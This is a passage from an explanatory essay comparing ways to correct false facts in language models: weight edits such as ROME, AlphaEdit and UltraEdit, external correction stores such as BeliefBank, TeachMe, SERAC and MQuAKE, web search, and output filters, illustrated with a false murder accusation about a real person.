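The main reason was a testing practice called teacher forcing. Each word a model produces depends on the words before it. Earlier tests supplied the correct previous words at every step, even if the model would have written different ones, and stopped at the length of the correct answer. Suppose the right date is 12 May 1980 and the edited model would write "3 June 1975". Under teacher forcing, it is given "12" before it produces the month and "12 May" before it produces the year. It may then get both right and score two thirds for a date it would never have given a user. Because the test stops at the length of the correct answer,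 the model also isn't penalised if it would have gone on to contradict that answer.

Yang and colleagues also edited models repeatedly, as a provider would have to, and found that the methods failed drastically by 1,000 edits. This is a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Newer methods better protect the facts a model already holds. *AlphaEdit*, by Fang and colleagues (2025), restricts each change to directions that the protected keys hardly use. The small example has no such direction, because its five landmarks together use both numbers, but a real layer has plenty. The paper reports that this step raised the performance of existing methods by 36.7% on average. *UltraEdit* (2025) computes each edit directly, without first searching for a value, and reports that accuracy stayed high after as many as a million edits to one model.

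If these results also hold for free-form answers, the problem of damage from successive edits may be on its way to being solved, at least for isolated facts. The methods do less to update other facts that depend on the edited one. Protecting everything the model already holds can even hinder these updates, because some of it should change along with the edited fact. Even after a million edits, a person who asked for one of them would have no way to find it in the weights. She could only ask the model questions and judge from its answers.

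### Keeping the correction outside the model

Stating a fact in the prompt worked well, which suggests leaving the weights unchanged and storing corrections separately from the model. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried this before ROME existed.

*BeliefBank* (Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gave a question-answering model a separate memory of its yes-or-no answers, each with a confidence, and a set of constraints between them. Suppose the model has answered that a swallow is a bird, with a confidence of 0.9, and that a swallow is a fish, with 0.6. These answers conflict with the constraint that no bird is a fish, which has a weight of 1. A solver finds the resolution with the smallest penalty. The penalty is 0.6 for giving up "fish", 0.9 for giving up "bird" and 1 for ignoring the constraint, so the solver gives up "fish". The program then adds relevant entries from the memory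 to later questions, which made the model's answers more accurate and more consistent with each other without changing the model's own weights.

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2022) describes TeachMe, a program that lets people make the corrections that the solver made in BeliefBank. TeachMe answers science questions and shows the statements behind each answer. A user who disagrees can reject a statement or supply a missing one, much as MYCIN's experts did with TEIRESIAS. TeachMe stores this feedback and retrieves it for similar questions later. With simulated users, feedback on a quarter of the training questions brought the program within 1% of the score it reached with feedback on all of them. Feedback from real users improved its score on unseen questions by over 15%.

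Both programs dealt with simple general knowledge, and neither had to handle users who were mistaken or lying. But anyone could read the corrections, and a user who changed her mind could withdraw one.

Later systems apply the same idea to facts that change. SERAC, from Mitchell and colleagues' *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), stores each correction as text. A small classifier checks whether a new question falls within a correction's scope, and if none applies, the original model answers as before. *MQuAKE* introduced a system that splits a long question into steps and checks each intermediate answer against a list of corrected facts. So it can find the new prime minister in the list before it looks for the prime minister's spouse, and on questions with several steps it did much better than editing the weights.

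OpenAI's search nudge also belongs to this family, and its store is the web. Results from OpenAI's own tests, reproduced by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, suggest that web access helps. When GPT-5 Thinking wrote short biographies of notable people, 3.7% of its claims were false without web access and 1.0% with it. When OpenAI's models answered a different set of questions about people without the web, their accuracy ranged from 15.5% for a small open model to 70% for GPT-4.5.

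These tests cover people about whom a search can find information. A search for a private person may return nothing, which leaves the model only its weights to rely on. For Holmen, a search probably finds mostly coverage of his complaint, and every article puts his name next to the word "murder". A good model will treat the accusation as false, but Holmen can't control what the search finds, whereas a TeachMe user could edit her own store.

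An external correction also works only if the system retrieves it and the model then follows it. The tests of assistants' memories showed that neither is guaranteed.

### Filter, weight edit or external correction

| | Output filter | Weight edit | External correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a user could inspect | The blocked name or detail, if the provider disclosed it | Only the model's changed answers | The correction itself, with its source and date if the system records them |
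| How far the change reaches | Every prompt or answer that matches, perhaps including people with the same name | Usually other wordings of the fact, often not its consequences, sometimes unrelated facts | Every answer for which the system retrieves it and the model follows it |
| How to undo it | Remove the entry from the list | Subtract the saved change, which later edits may complicate | Retract the entry |

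Subtracting a weight edit may not fully reverse it if other edits have followed. In the landmark example, an engineer could save the Space Needle change, (1, 4), and subtract it after the Smith Tower has moved too, which leaves W at (0, −7). Moving only the Smith Tower would have produced (−0.6, −4.6). The results differ because ROME calculated the second change from weights that already contained the first. To remove all effects of the first edit, an engineer has to go back to the original weights and repeat every later edit.

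A filter is the quickest remedy, and speed probably matters most when the false statement is an accusation of murder. It is also the crudest, because it supplies no correct information and blocking a name hides accurate statements along with the false one. A filter on Holmen's name would have stopped ChatGPT from repeating the invented crime, but a customer who asked about his business would have got no answer. Schrems's complaint is a better fit for an external correction, since his date of birth is short, easy to verify and unlikely to need changing.

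For a service that one company runs, an external correction with a filter as a stopgap looks better than a weight edit in nearly every respect. The argument is different for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it without the developer's filters, corrections or web search. It will still produce whatever its weights make likely. Only a change to the weights is included when someone downloads the model, and it doesn't fix the copies people already have.
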